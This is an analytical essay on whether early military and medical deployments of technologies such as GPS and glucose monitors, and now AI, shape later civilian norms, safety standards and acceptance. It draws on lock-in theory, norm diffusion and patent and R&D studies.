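# How military and medical beachhead deployments shape the later civilian spread of AI

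## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

A beachhead deployment is an early use of a technology in one narrow, demanding setting from which it may later spread to others. The Global Positioning System (GPS) reached the public through the US military, which built it for its own use. The government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until President Clinton ended the practice in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000). The continuous glucose monitor, a body-worn sensor that tracks blood sugar, reached the public through medicine. *Expanding the horizon of continuous glucose monitoring* describes the first approved device, from 1999, which hid its readings from the wearer until a physician downloaded them.

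In both cases the first serious users worked in a high-stakes setting, meaning one where an error can kill or seriously injure, and some of the rules were already in place when ordinary buyers arrived. Many people expect the same of artificial intelligence. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, write that military safety-engineering standards can set precedents for how engineers evaluate civilian systems, "and vice versa". They make this point in passing; their main criticism is that AI companies are loosening the limits on how much risk defence systems may carry. If influence can run both ways, a resemblance between a military rule and a civilian one does not show which rule influenced the other.

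Three US agencies appear repeatedly in the evidence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks whether drugs and medical devices are safe and effective. The Department of Defense is the US defence ministry, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services, including software, for civilian federal agencies.

### The word "beachhead"

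The term "beachhead" comes from amphibious warfare, where the position is valuable mainly for the operations it makes possible. The US joint doctrine publication *JP 3-02* defines it as an area on a hostile shore that, when seized and held, allows troops and supplies to keep landing and provides room for later operations. An older Army and Navy text, HyperWar's *Joint Overseas Expeditions*, adds that the area must be deep enough to keep the beach out of range of enemy light artillery (about 10,000 yards) at first, and eventually of medium artillery (about 15,000 yards).

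Geoffrey Moore brought the word "beachhead" into marketing with *Crossing The Chasm*, first published in 1991. He describes how many new products sell early to enthusiasts and visionaries and then stall, because the cautious majority (Moore's "pragmatists") want to see the product working for people like themselves before they buy. His remedy, modeled on the Normandy landings of 1944, is for a young company to put everything into dominating one small market and then expand from there. This helps word of mouth, because four or five customers in a single industry will meet and compare notes, while one or two in each of five or ten industries never will. Moore's model case is Apple's Macintosh, which won the graphics departments of large corporations, spread to marketing and sales staff in the same companies, and then reached the advertising agencies and publishers who exchanged files with them.

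Moore was writing about sales. He wants a beachhead to yield customers who will recommend the product, and when he calls the Macintosh a "standard" inside those firms, he means the computer that colleagues had agreed to use. Whether the first customers also set the safety rules for everyone after them is a separate question, and his mechanism gives some reason to doubt it. Pragmatists listen to people in their own field, chemists to chemists and lawyers to lawyers, so an infantry battalion's recommendation would carry little weight with a family choosing a phone. If military or medical use does shape what the public later gets, it probably does so through something other than recommendations between buyers, such as a regulator or a written standard.

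A product can also reach the mass market without a beachhead. Moore concedes that Microsoft never followed his advice, having started with an operating system that IBM's success had already made standard. Much of AI also seems to have skipped the beachhead. In *AI Is Crossing the Chasm*, Nielsen (2025) observes that people adopted low-risk uses such as entertainment and drafting faster than high-risk ones such as driving and surgery.

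### Norms, safety standards and acceptance

The claim that early use "sets the terms" for later use may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

They may mean norms, which are shared expectations about what people may do with a technology, whether or not those expectations are law. GPS began with a norm of two classes of user. The US government degraded the signal that civilians received, using a feature called *Selective Availability*. According to Lopez, who covered the end of the degradation for the aviation outlet FlightGlobal, civilian accuracy improved from about 100 metres to 10 metres or better. The norm had governed civilian use for years by then. The government's page on Selective Availability says that in 2007 it decided to buy the next generation of satellites without the feature. The norm therefore fell short of lock-in, the state in which an early choice persists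 because switching has become too costly.

Or they may mean safety standards, the written procedures and requirements for showing that a system is safe enough to use. The glucose monitor is the better example here. Americans needed a prescription for one until 2024. On March 5 of that year, the FDA cleared a model for sale over the counter, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA Clears First OTC Continuous Glucose Monitor*. The FDA's announcement cited a clinical study in which the new device performed much like existing monitors of its class, so medical devices were the standard for the consumer one. The agency also limited the product's intended use (the purpose a maker claims for it, which largely decides whether medical device law applies) to exclude the people an error would hurt most. Buyers must be adults who do not take insulin, and the monitor is not for anyone with dangerous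 episodes of low blood sugar, because it does not sound an alarm when these occur.

The last possible meaning is public acceptance: people's willingness to use a technology, or to put up with others using it. Military use did not create enough acceptance of GPS by itself. In 1996 the Clinton administration made it an explicit goal to "encourage acceptance" of GPS in civilian life, and it promised to end the degradation, a military norm that stood in the way. Even after the government switched the degradation off, civilian users worried that it might return, and the government made its 2007 decision partly in response to that worry.

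Nuclear power also shows that a technology's safety methods can spread even when the technology itself leads to few later innovations. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (Schmid, 2017) lists the light-water reactor among military-funded technologies that led to few later innovations, in contrast to the internet and semiconductors. But engineers still apply risk-analysis methods to safety-critical systems of every kind that Khlaaf and West trace to the nuclear programme of the same era.

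### Directions of travel and transfer channels

The movement of a technology from military to civilian use is called spin-off, and GPS is a textbook case. Movement the other way, from civilian to military use, is spin-on. *U.S. Military Innovation In The 21st Century* applies that word to commercial inventions that the US armed forces adopted, with biometrics and AI as its two cases. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, give examples:

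- The Department of Defense used Google's AI to analyse aerial and satellite imagery in a programme called Project Maven.
- The US Army tested Microsoft's HoloLens headset as an aid to soldiers' awareness of the battlefield.
- The defence software company Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant that ran on a freely available language model from EleutherAI, whose makers had not, as far as anyone can tell, designed it for war.

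The dependence now extends beyond single products. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes military systems that rely on public cloud computing, general-purpose models and civilian researchers, and warns that this shared infrastructure could become a lawful target in war.

The claim could still hold even if AI were purely a case of spin-on, where the military adopts civilian technology, because a technology and the rules for its use can originate in different places. A model may begin as a consumer product, enter a defence ministry on special conditions, and return to civilian offices with some of those conditions attached. Testing the claim in that case means tracing each condition to where it was first written down.

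Tracing how an early use of AI affects a later one requires identifying a transfer channel, the concrete route by which the influence travels. Schmid takes from the economist David Mowery three ways in which defence spending can feed civilian innovation: it funds laboratories and researchers, creates a large early customer, and adds to the stock of knowledge that later inventors draw on. These routes explain why there might be more civilian technology, but they explain little about the rules that govern it, so a longer list is needed. US law already takes a broad view of what the military and civilian sectors can share. The statutory definition of "dual use" that the Potomac Institute quotes covers standards, processes and purchasing practices as well as products. Six channels matter here.

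- The same product. Soldiers and motorists take their position from the same GPS satellites, so a military decision about the signal reached every civilian receiver at once.
- The same supplier. Rolls-Royce's Avon jet engine entered military service before a civil version powered the Comet airliner, as HEC Paris' *What future spillovers will defence tech create* recounts. In medicine, Dexcom (2024) advertised its over-the-counter glucose sensor as the work of the makers of its established G7 monitor.
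- The same engineers. Chauncey Starr worked on the Manhattan Project, moved to a company developing commercial nuclear power, and became a founder of modern risk analysis.
- The same document. Khlaaf and West point to MIL-STD-882, the Department of Defense's standard for finding hazards and deciding how much risk is acceptable. Civilian engineers can borrow such a text or cite it.
- The same regulator. The FDA oversaw glucose monitors when only a doctor could prescribe them, and it oversees the ones on open sale.
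- The same public. People carry memories and worries from one use to the next, as GPS users did after 2000.

Channels can also be blocked. Schmid summarises a 1992 study by John Alic and colleagues, which described military and commercial innovation as two largely separate systems. Secrecy, export controls and intellectual property rules keep knowledge inside the defence sector. Military performance requirements push prices beyond what civilian buyers will pay, and the accounting rules for defence contracts discourage ordinary firms from entering the business. For example, a classified test procedure cannot become a civilian standard until someone declassifies it.

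### Three tests for influence

We can say that an early use shaped a later one only if the early use came first, we can trace a channel from it to the later use, and the later outcome would have been different without the early use.

The order of deployment is often hard to establish. The 1999 glucose monitor clearly preceded the consumer version, but *Challenges of Wearable Biosensors and Ways to Overcome Them* traces wearable health devices in general to the 1990s, when NASA was monitoring astronauts and the US Army was building wearable computers for soldiers. Those devices recorded pulse, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. Whether consumer health sensors had a medical or a military beachhead therefore depends on whether one traces the glucose sensor alone or wearable health devices as a group.

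One way to trace a channel is what political scientists call process tracing, in which the researcher breaks a supposed cause into steps and looks for evidence that each step took place. In a bachelor's thesis, *Diffusion Requirements of Military AI*, Bayer (2023) does this in three steps for the US military's adoption of commercial AI. For rules, the best evidence is usually written, such as a civilian standard that cites its military predecessor or a contract clause that reappears word for word.

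However, a channel may carry less than it seems to. Starr went from working on the bomb to working on nuclear power, but he based his proposed risk threshold for nuclear power on the risks that people already accept in routine living. A risk threshold is the level of expected harm above which a system may not be used without further action, and Starr put the upper bound at about 100 deaths a year per million people. His career alone is therefore weak evidence that civilian nuclear safety inherited a wartime attitude to risk.

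The counterfactual is the hardest of the three to establish. Schmid's account of defence funding makes the right kind of comparison, holding that military money helps civilian innovation if it brings in more resources than there would have been "in the absence of such funding". GPS is a strong case because the government degraded the civilian signal for national security reasons, which a civilian owner would not have had. The glucose monitor is a weaker case. The FDA regulates medical devices whoever buys them, so a company that had gone straight to consumers with a blood-sugar sensor would very likely have dealt with the same agency. The prescription devices did have an influence, because they gave the FDA something to compare the new one with, but it was smaller than "medicine set the rules" implies.

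Two fields that face the same hazard may write similar rules without either copying the other, since the number of sensible ways to stop a machine from injuring its operator is limited. Researchers can sometimes tell whether one field copied the other by finding a place where the high-stakes use never happened, or came later, and checking whether the civilian rules turned out the same. For most technologies, nobody has made that comparison.

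### The selection problem

Almost everyone who argues that the military shapes civilian technology mentions the internet and GPS, which people remember because they spread. These examples show that some famous civilian technologies had a military start, but we would have the same examples even if only two in a hundred military technologies had reached civilians. Testing the claim about beachheads requires knowing what share of military technologies reached civilians and what share of those arrived with their rules intact.

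Moore's evidence has the same weakness. He supports the niche strategy with four companies he picked because they had crossed the chasm, and with pen-computer makers such as Go and Momenta, which ignored niches and burned through tens of millions of dollars. A fair test would also count the companies that dominated a niche and never expanded beyond it.

Schmid found near-consensus among scholars that modern military technology spreads poorly, but the empirical work behind that view consisted, with few exceptions, of case studies. The choice of cases can therefore bias conclusions towards pessimism as well as optimism. A scholar who picks stealth aircraft will conclude that nothing leaves the defence world, and one who picks semiconductors will conclude the opposite. To avoid this bias, Schmid assembled a large set of patents, most of them obscure. A full count is still difficult because governments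 often conceal what their defence programmes produce, and a technology that failed inside a classified programme may never enter anyone's data.

Evidence about rules is also subject to selection bias. A study that works backwards from today's civilian standards can find the safety requirements that were carried over from military manuals, but it will miss those that civilian engineers considered and rejected, which may have left no trace.

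## Theories of why a first use might bind later ones

Economics offers the most exact explanation of why early uses shape later ones. Many technologies become more attractive as more people use them, because makers learn from experience, trained operators become easier to find, and users can exchange parts or files. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. Where the effect is strong, the first buyers change what later buyers will want.

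### Arthur's model of competing technologies

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two technologies, A and B, competing for buyers who arrive one at a time. Each buyer chooses whichever is worth more to them on arrival and keeps it. Buyers of type R naturally prefer A and buyers of type S prefer B, but each adoption of a technology adds a fixed amount to its value for the next buyer.

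Suppose that type R buyers are armed forces and type S buyers are civilians. Before any sales, the armed forces value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, while civilians value A at 8 and B at 10. Each purchase of a technology adds 1 to its value for later buyers. A civilian who arrived first would choose B. But if the armed forces have already bought three units of A, the civilian values A at 11 (8 plus 3) and B at 10, and so chooses A. That purchase raises A's value to 12 for the next civilian, and the gap grows with every sale. The market is then locked in to A, because no later civilian has a reason to choose B.

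Now suppose the military product suits civilians badly, so they value A at only 5. The same three purchases raise that value to 8, but civilians still choose B, which they value at 10.

| Military purchases of A so far | Value of A to civilians who start at 8 | Value of A to civilians who start at 5 | Value of B to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
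| 3 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| 6 | 14 | 11 | 10 |

The general condition for A to capture the civilians is:

A's lead in adopters > (civilians' starting value for B − their starting value for A) ÷ value added per adopter

The right-hand side is 2 in the first case, so three purchases are enough. It is 5 in the second, so the armed forces would have to buy six. The value added per adopter matters just as much. In *Path Dependence*, Puffert tabulates a version in which it takes ten adopters to add 1, and even civilians who start at 8 do not choose A until it is more than 20 adopters ahead. A beachhead therefore binds later users only where the returns to adoption are large relative to the difference between their needs and those of the first users.

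In the second case, once six civilians have bought B, it is worth 14 (8 plus 6) to the armed forces and A is worth only 13, so they switch to the civilian product. The model that explains how civilians might adopt a military technology therefore also produces spin-on when the civilian market is large enough and different enough from the military one.

Arthur was mainly interested in chance events, and he let the two types of buyer arrive in random order. With the first set of numbers, A starts with an even chance of taking the whole market if buyers who find A and B equally good follow their natural preference. A beachhead that gives A a lead of one purchase raises that chance to two in three, a lead of two raises it to five in six, and a lead of three makes it certain.

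*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, describes what Arthur considered the most common real case. A technology suits the conditions in which people first adopt it, but by the time those conditions change, users and supporting machinery have adapted to it. Arthur noted that this amounts to a run of type R buyers followed only by type S buyers, as in the military beachhead example.

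Railways show how long the effect can last. George Stephenson had worked with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches on primitive tramways serving a few coal mines near Newcastle, and he kept it for the first modern railways. According to Puffert, engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, yet over half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's, because a new line benefits from matching the lines it connects to.

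Even in theory, lock-in does not always happen. Arthur points out that if the gains from experience run out, two technologies can share a market indefinitely, and that some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive once engineers have used the best dam sites.

*Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) extended this reasoning from products to conventions and organisations. In David's account, shared experience lets people predict one another's behaviour and so coordinate without central direction, and the codes through which an organisation communicates resemble durable equipment. A safety standard plausibly works the same way. As more firms use it, more engineers know it and more inspectors can check it. Whether it spreads from one field to another would then depend on how much the two fields' needs differ.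 A procedure for listing a machine's hazards might suit an airline almost as well as an air force, but a rule about how many deaths are tolerable might suit the airline very badly.

### The dispute over harmful lock-in

In the worked example, lock-in doesn't harm the civilians, because each gets one unit more from A than if every civilian had chosen B. Arthur also built an example in which buyers as a group end up worse off once there are enough of them. A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after. After ninety adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next buyer, but B would have been worth 31 if those ninety people had chosen it instead.

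Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), doubted that early choices often lock people into a worse option. They divided path dependence, in which outcomes depend on earlier events, into three degrees. In the first, history determines the outcome, but the outcome is as good as any other. In the second, people later regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. Only the third is a real failure: a better option was available, someone knew or could have found out, and people still ended up with the worse one. For that to happen, someone who could see the better option must pass up the chance to profit from it. The owner of the better technology, for instance, could sell at a loss to the first buyers and recover the money later.

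Their main case is the home video recorder. Sony began selling its Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA released a machine using the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Beta. Sony had chosen a cassette the size of a paperback, while VHS used a larger one that held more tape, and buyers cared more about recording a whole film or football game. In Arthur's terms, Sony's lead was too small to outweigh most buyers' preference for longer recordings.

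The video recorder also had a professional beachhead. Ampex demonstrated the first commercially viable machine in 1956 and sold it to broadcasters, but the company saw no large consumer market and left the home market to Sony. Later manufacturers had access to Ampex's patents, but the format broadcasters used did not become the household format.

Defenders of path dependence reply that harm was never the main point. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David argues that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a market to fail. Puffert adds that people usually have poor foresight about new and unproven products, so a market can settle before anyone knows which option would have been better. In the argument over the QWERTY keyboard, the two sides address different questions. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak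 layout were dubious, and they cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. David argued that QWERTY won because typing schools taught touch-typing on it first, and Puffert observes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed this explanation.

The critics seem to be right that markets often correct expensive mistakes, and anyone who says that military origins have left civilians with an inferior technology should have to show that a better one was available. However, a beachhead can set the terms for later users without making them worse off, so the rarity of harmful lock-in is not evidence against the broader claim that a first use can bind later ones. The objection also relies on owners who can profit from replacing an inferior technology, and no seller stands to gain by replacing a safety rule that a ministry wrote. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their negative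 finding to private markets and added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

### The dilemma of control

Early choices that may bind later ones are hard to make carefully. The British scholar David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

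Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the dependence on oil. Today the harms are obvious, but changing the car means changing many other things that have grown up around it. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and Genus and Stirling relate it to Arthur's lock-in.

A beachhead can partly resolve the dilemma by exposing harms while there are only a few demanding users, so that makers can correct them before the public adopts the technology. This can work for harms that occur each time someone uses the product, such as false readings from a sensor. It works much less well for harms that come from scale. For example, using a few hundred army lorries in 1908 would have taught makers a lot about brakes, but very little about the smog that large numbers of vehicles would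 cause.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can find quickly and undo cheaply. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much of it to pay for without some forecast of the mistakes to come. He also argues that people can predict the effects of many technologies to some degree. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to predict than those of the car in 1908. These seem to me good objections to the dilemma as a strict either/or, but they don't refute its practical point that knowledge tends to grow as the room for change shrinks.

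Collingridge also identified conditions that make correction harder, several of which are common in defence. Rivalry between states narrows the options people consider. Secrecy protects official facts from criticism. Large, expensive projects with long lead times take years to reverse. His examples of such projects include the US space shuttle and nuclear power, where the light-water reactor grew out of military funding.

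One of his examples is a safety standard. In the 1930s a single scientist, Kehoe, was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings became the basis for a mistaken limit on safe exposure. A risk threshold can become entrenched just as a machine can, and a small group of experts is enough to entrench it.

### How norms spread

The buyers in Arthur's model don't consider whether they ought to use A. The standard account of how such norms develop comes from international relations. *Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a "life cycle" in which a norm emerges, spreads rapidly, and is finally taken for granted.

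Norms emerge because particular people campaign for them. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Such campaigners need an organisation to work from, and usually need governments to adopt the norm and write it into formal rules.

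If a norm's advocates win over enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink say this rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach twenty countries, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 to 1930. Another forty-eight or so followed in the next twenty years, including countries with no domestic pressure for it. By then governments were adopting the norm to look legitimate, to fit in with other states, or to be well thought of.

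A norm's spread also depends on which states adopt it. Support from France and Britain, which both produced land mines, probably helped the campaign to ban them in 1997. Support from a state that neither made nor used mines would have helped less. But the norm spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty. A defence ministry's norm for AI may therefore have a strong influence on weapons and much less on products that the ministry hardly buys.

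In the last stage, people follow the norm without discussing it. Much of this acceptance comes from professional training, which teaches people what to value as well as how to do a job. Finnemore and Sikkink contrast doctors, who are trained to value life above all else, with soldiers, who are trained to sacrifice life for strategic goals. If professionals bring their norms with them into new settings, medical norms should spread into civilian life more easily than military ones, because few civilians accept that their deaths might serve a strategic goal.

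Many norms never reach a tipping point. Those that do often resemble a norm that people already hold, but somebody has to argue that the two are alike. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress under that name, since many people approve of male circumcision. They gained support when they called the practice mutilation and presented it as violence against women. By the same reasoning, even if a military or medical rule for AI comes first, it will move into general use only if someone persuades civilian users that their situation is similar enough.

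Finnemore and Sikkink were writing about states, and a hospital or a software company does not have the same reasons to care about its standing. But they cite work that finds a similar pattern in domestic social norms. They also offer a useful way to detect a norm, which is to look for people who feel obliged to explain why they departed from it. When the United States justified keeping mines in Korea, it showed that it recognised the norm against them.

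### Sullivan's "abnormal technology"

All of these theories leave open whether the first users learn anything worth passing on. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026), who teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point, gives reasons to think that armed forces may not. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI will spread as gradually as electricity did, but they make an exception for military AI, which they say has dynamics of its own. Sullivan starts from this exception and argues that these dynamics weaken the feedback that normally slows a technology down and corrects it.

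He begins with incentives. A company with a working business has little reason to rush, and a doctor who relies on an untested tool may face a lawsuit. But a commander worries that an enemy might get the tool first. The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy requires the department to treat delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Units that do not make meaningful use of AI in their exercises may have their resources reviewed.

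Others also bear most of the losses when the technology fails. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Sullivan sees this as a willingness to absorb losses that no business would accept, and taxpayers cover those losses. Other people lose their lives. Israeli AI tools raised the number of targets identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. The law of war requires attackers to weigh expected civilian harm separately for each strike, so a longer list of lawful targets can lead to many more civilian deaths even if every strike complies.

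Secrecy can also hide the mistakes of military AI. A judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but on a battlefield even the people involved often struggle to establish what happened, and they have reasons to record a decision as correct. Outsiders cannot check because governments classify the data and courts tend to defer to them.

Sullivan warns that governance tools designed for civilian AI may fail in the military. Applied to beachheads, where lessons would move the other way, his argument could imply that military lessons will be bad ones, or that few will get out at all. The second possibility would limit the harm from the first, since no bad lessons would reach civilians if secrecy were complete.

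In practice secrecy is selective. "Test in Ukraine", a programme run by the government-backed organisation Brave1, lets foreign companies try their weapons at the front and gives them performance data and expert feedback almost at once. A civilian regulator who later assesses a related product may have no way to learn whom it injured. Suppliers will probably spread knowledge about performance while most knowledge about harm stays secret, so any reputation that reaches the public will probably lean towards success.

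This contrast probably makes civilian feedback look better than it is, since drivers did not pay for the smog they caused either. Military feedback is also not always weak, because an army has good reason to notice when faulty equipment kills its own soldiers. I expect military experience to be a better guide to whether a system works for its operator than to whether it is safe for bystanders, and civilian regulators need to know both.

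Medicine is almost the reverse case. Sullivan uses health care as an example of an industry where AI tools are mature but professional caution and the threat of liability make users reluctant. Lessons from a medical beachhead should arrive more slowly and with better evidence. The threat of liability may also keep doctors using standard practice after something better has appeared.

### What the theories predict

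None of these writers set out to explain beachhead deployments, so the predictions below extend their arguments.

| Theory | Norms | Safety standards | Public acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns | An early norm persists where people gain by all following the same one. | Civilians adopt an early standard if their hazards are similar and many engineers already know the method. Otherwise they write their own. | Acceptance grows as more people use the technology, if later users want much the same from it. |
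| Dilemma of control | Norms are easiest to change during the beachhead, when people know least about the harms. | Early risk thresholds outlast the evidence for them. | Objections come late, because mass use reveals harms that a small early use could not. |
| Norm life cycle | A norm spreads only if people campaign for it and enough important users adopt it. Many norms stall. | Standards move with the professions that teach them, so medical ones move more easily than military ones. | People eventually stop debating the practice, but only after the norm has spread widely. |
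| Abnormal technology | Military norms favour speed, and civilian users who can face lawsuits resist them. | Military standards arrive with little public evidence behind them, and medical ones with more. | Acceptance rests on reputation, so the disclosure of past failures can damage it. |

If a civilian standard cites a military one and the two fields face similar hazards, that fits increasing returns. If civilian engineers kept a military risk threshold after better evidence appeared, that fits Collingridge. If a practice moved from defence to civilian offices without any campaign, and nobody bothers to justify breaking it, that would be a problem for Finnemore and Sikkink's account, and the practice might be better described as a habit of purchasing departments than as a norm.

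The theories seem to conflict most over military safety standards. Increasing returns suggest that civilian industries with similar hazards will adopt them, while Sullivan's argument suggests that the relevant experience will stay hidden. Both could be true of the same standard, since an armed force can publish a procedure and still classify the accident records that led to it.

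## What patents, research spending and adoption figures show

If secrecy stopped most of what armed forces learn from reaching civilians, as Sullivan's argument might suggest, there should be signs of it in patents and research budgets. Both cover thousands of mostly obscure technologies, so using them avoids the bias of arguing from famous successes like GPS and the internet. Adoption figures help answer a separate question, whether armed forces and hospitals were early users of AI at all.

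### How far military inventions spread

A patent application has to cite the earlier patents that show the state of the art. Economists therefore measure how far an invention has spread by counting the later patents that cite it. Schmid did this for 17,735 inventions from 2006 to 2010, all from the 35 organisations that filed the most military patents, including Boeing, Raytheon and the US Navy. He compared 2,112 military inventions, which ranged from a system for refuelling one drone from another to a double-barrelled firearm, with civilian inventions by the same organisations. He also adjusted for the breadth of each invention, the size of its field, the number of countries where its owner sought protection, and the year.

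The military inventions received about 3 per cent fewer citations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from roughly 11 per cent fewer to 6 per cent more, so the large disadvantage most scholars expected is unlikely in this sample. The evidence against a large disadvantage is weaker outside the United States. Without the American patents, the gap grows to about 10 per cent, which is still not statistically significant, and the margin of error extends to about 21 per cent fewer. Patents held by government agencies spread about as well as those held by companies.

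However, Schmid counted citations from every later patent, including other military ones, because he believed that exchange within the defence industry also strengthens civilian innovation. A missile patent that only missile designers cite therefore counts as having spread. His finding shows that later inventors build on military inventions, but not that civilians use them as readily as they use other civilians' inventions. Inventions that governments kept secret are also missing from the data.

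*Guns and butter*, a study in the Journal of Strategic Studies, comes closer to measuring spin-off. It covers 116,097 active defence patents published between 2012 and 2022. To track knowledge moving into defence, it counts the civilian patents that these patents cite, and to track knowledge moving out, it counts the civilian patents that later cite them. Only citations within a single country are included. The study concludes that the US defence sector is especially good at drawing on the country's advanced civilian technology, and this flow into defence is the one that matters most for AI. The study describes its measure as noisy.

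Schmid suggests that military inventions do so well despite export controls and classification because defence money may go disproportionately to general-purpose technologies, which have so many uses that they spread anyway. He takes the idea from the economist Vernon Ruttan, who traced six such technologies to military funding, including the computer and the semiconductor. Ruttan estimated that without this funding the first web browser would have appeared in 2002 instead of 1990. Schmid did not test his explanation. Even if it is correct, the browser's twelve-year head start would be evidence about the pace of invention, with very little bearing on who wrote the rules for using the web.

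### What defence research money does to private research

When governments pay for research, they might displace private research, for example by hiring engineers whom companies would otherwise have employed. Economists call this crowding out. The opposite, crowding in, can happen when public money pays for a laboratory that a company also uses for commercial work.

It is hard to tell which effect dominates, because governments may give money to industries that were about to grow anyway. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, dealt with this by using changes in defence budgets that had little to do with business conditions. US military research spending rose under President Reagan, fell after the Cold War and rose again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Each swing affected aerospace far more than textiles, because aerospace depends more on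 defence money. They predicted each industry's defence funding from the national total and the industry's fixed share of it, then used only this predicted part to estimate the effect. Their data covered 26 industries in the mostly rich OECD countries over 23 years, and French companies from 1980 to 2015.

In simplified form, their main equation is:

log(private research spending) = α × log(government-funded research spending in the previous year) + controls

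An earlier version of *The intellectual spoils of war?* gives a preferred estimate of 0.518 for α, which means that 10 per cent more public money leads to about 5 per cent more private money in the same industry. It also estimates that $3.0 billion of defence research in the American aerospace industry in 2002 led companies to spend a further $1.9 billion of their own, or about 64 cents for each public dollar. The published version (Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti, 2023) reports a similar range of 5 to 6 per cent.

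The effect also crosses borders. When defence spending raises government-funded research in the American chemical industry, German chemical companies spend more on research too. Rules spread abroad less easily, because an American defence contract binds German firms only if they sign it.

The productivity gains are much smaller. US defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, and Moretti and colleagues estimate that this added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. They warn that their results do not show that defence research is the best way to stimulate innovation, because they did not compare it with other public research.

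In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) compared the effects of defence and non-defence research funding on business productivity. They identified large changes in the budgets Congress had approved for five agencies since the Second World War, choosing those that did not seem to be responses to the economy, and followed productivity for up to 15 years after each change. When non-defence funding raised the government's accumulated stock of research by 1 per cent, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2 per cent. They found little evidence of a lasting rise after increases in defence funding. Companies spent more on research at first, but this later reversed.

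They offer several possible reasons. Much military research is classified, and defence money goes mostly to developing and improving particular products, while non-defence money pays for more basic research. The benefits of defence research may also take longer than 15 years to appear. Their defence estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect is zero, and a gain as small as the one Moretti and colleagues calculated would be very hard to detect in national statistics, so the two studies are compatible. Defence money clearly gets companies to do more research in the short run, but there is little evidence that the wider economy benefits.

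### The long effect of wartime contracts

The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from the Second World War. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, worth roughly $7.4 billion at recent prices. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat matched the contracts to patent records and compared the technologies and places that received a lot of money with those that got little.

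NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* summarises an early version of their results. By 1970, American patenting in the technologies that the office had supported was more than 50 per cent higher than in Britain and France. Within the United States, patenting in the most heavily funded counties and fields rose sharply during the war, fell back to its old level, and then rose again over a long period. In communications and electronics manufacturing, places with twice as many wartime patents had 60 to 65 per cent more employment in the 1970s. Most of the growth took place in counties that were strong in these fields before the war, so the contracts mostly enlarged existing centres.

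Medicine had its own wartime programme, the Committee on Medical Research, set up in 1941. It funded work on malaria, burns, blood substitutes and much else, for about the cost of four hours of military operations. When it began, nobody could make enough penicillin to treat one patient, but by the end of the war there was enough for all Allied troops and for civilian use. Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, compared medical subjects the committee funded with subjects it did not. Research in the funded subjects grew rapidly after the war, especially where little work had existed before 1940. The types of drug the committee had worked on also produced significantly more new medicines in the 1950s and 1960s.

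The study also captures some transfer channels that citation counts miss. Gross and Sampat checked successive editions of a leading medical textbook and a popular clinical manual, and found that the committee's subjects were more likely to enter the postwar editions, after a delay of several years. This supports Finnemore and Sikkink's point that professional training carries practices into new settings. After the war, the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, took over the committee's projects and several of its procedures for choosing and managing research. The safety rules for the resulting drugs, however, came from civilian regulation, because the FDA had begun reviewing the safety of new drugs before the committee existed.

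### Knowledge and rules

All of these studies measure the spread of knowledge, not of norms or safety standards, and either can easily spread without the other. Civilian inventors might cite a patent for a military radar a hundred times without anyone adopting the procedure the air force used to decide the radar was safe. Conversely, the military hazard standard MIL-STD-882 is a document rather than an invention, so Schmid's method would count no citations to it even if every civilian engineer followed it.

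The studies show that companies that do defence research also do civilian research, and that the people and laboratories involved outlast the original contract. Habits of testing and documentation could plausibly have spread through the same channels, but showing that they did requires looking at the documents themselves.

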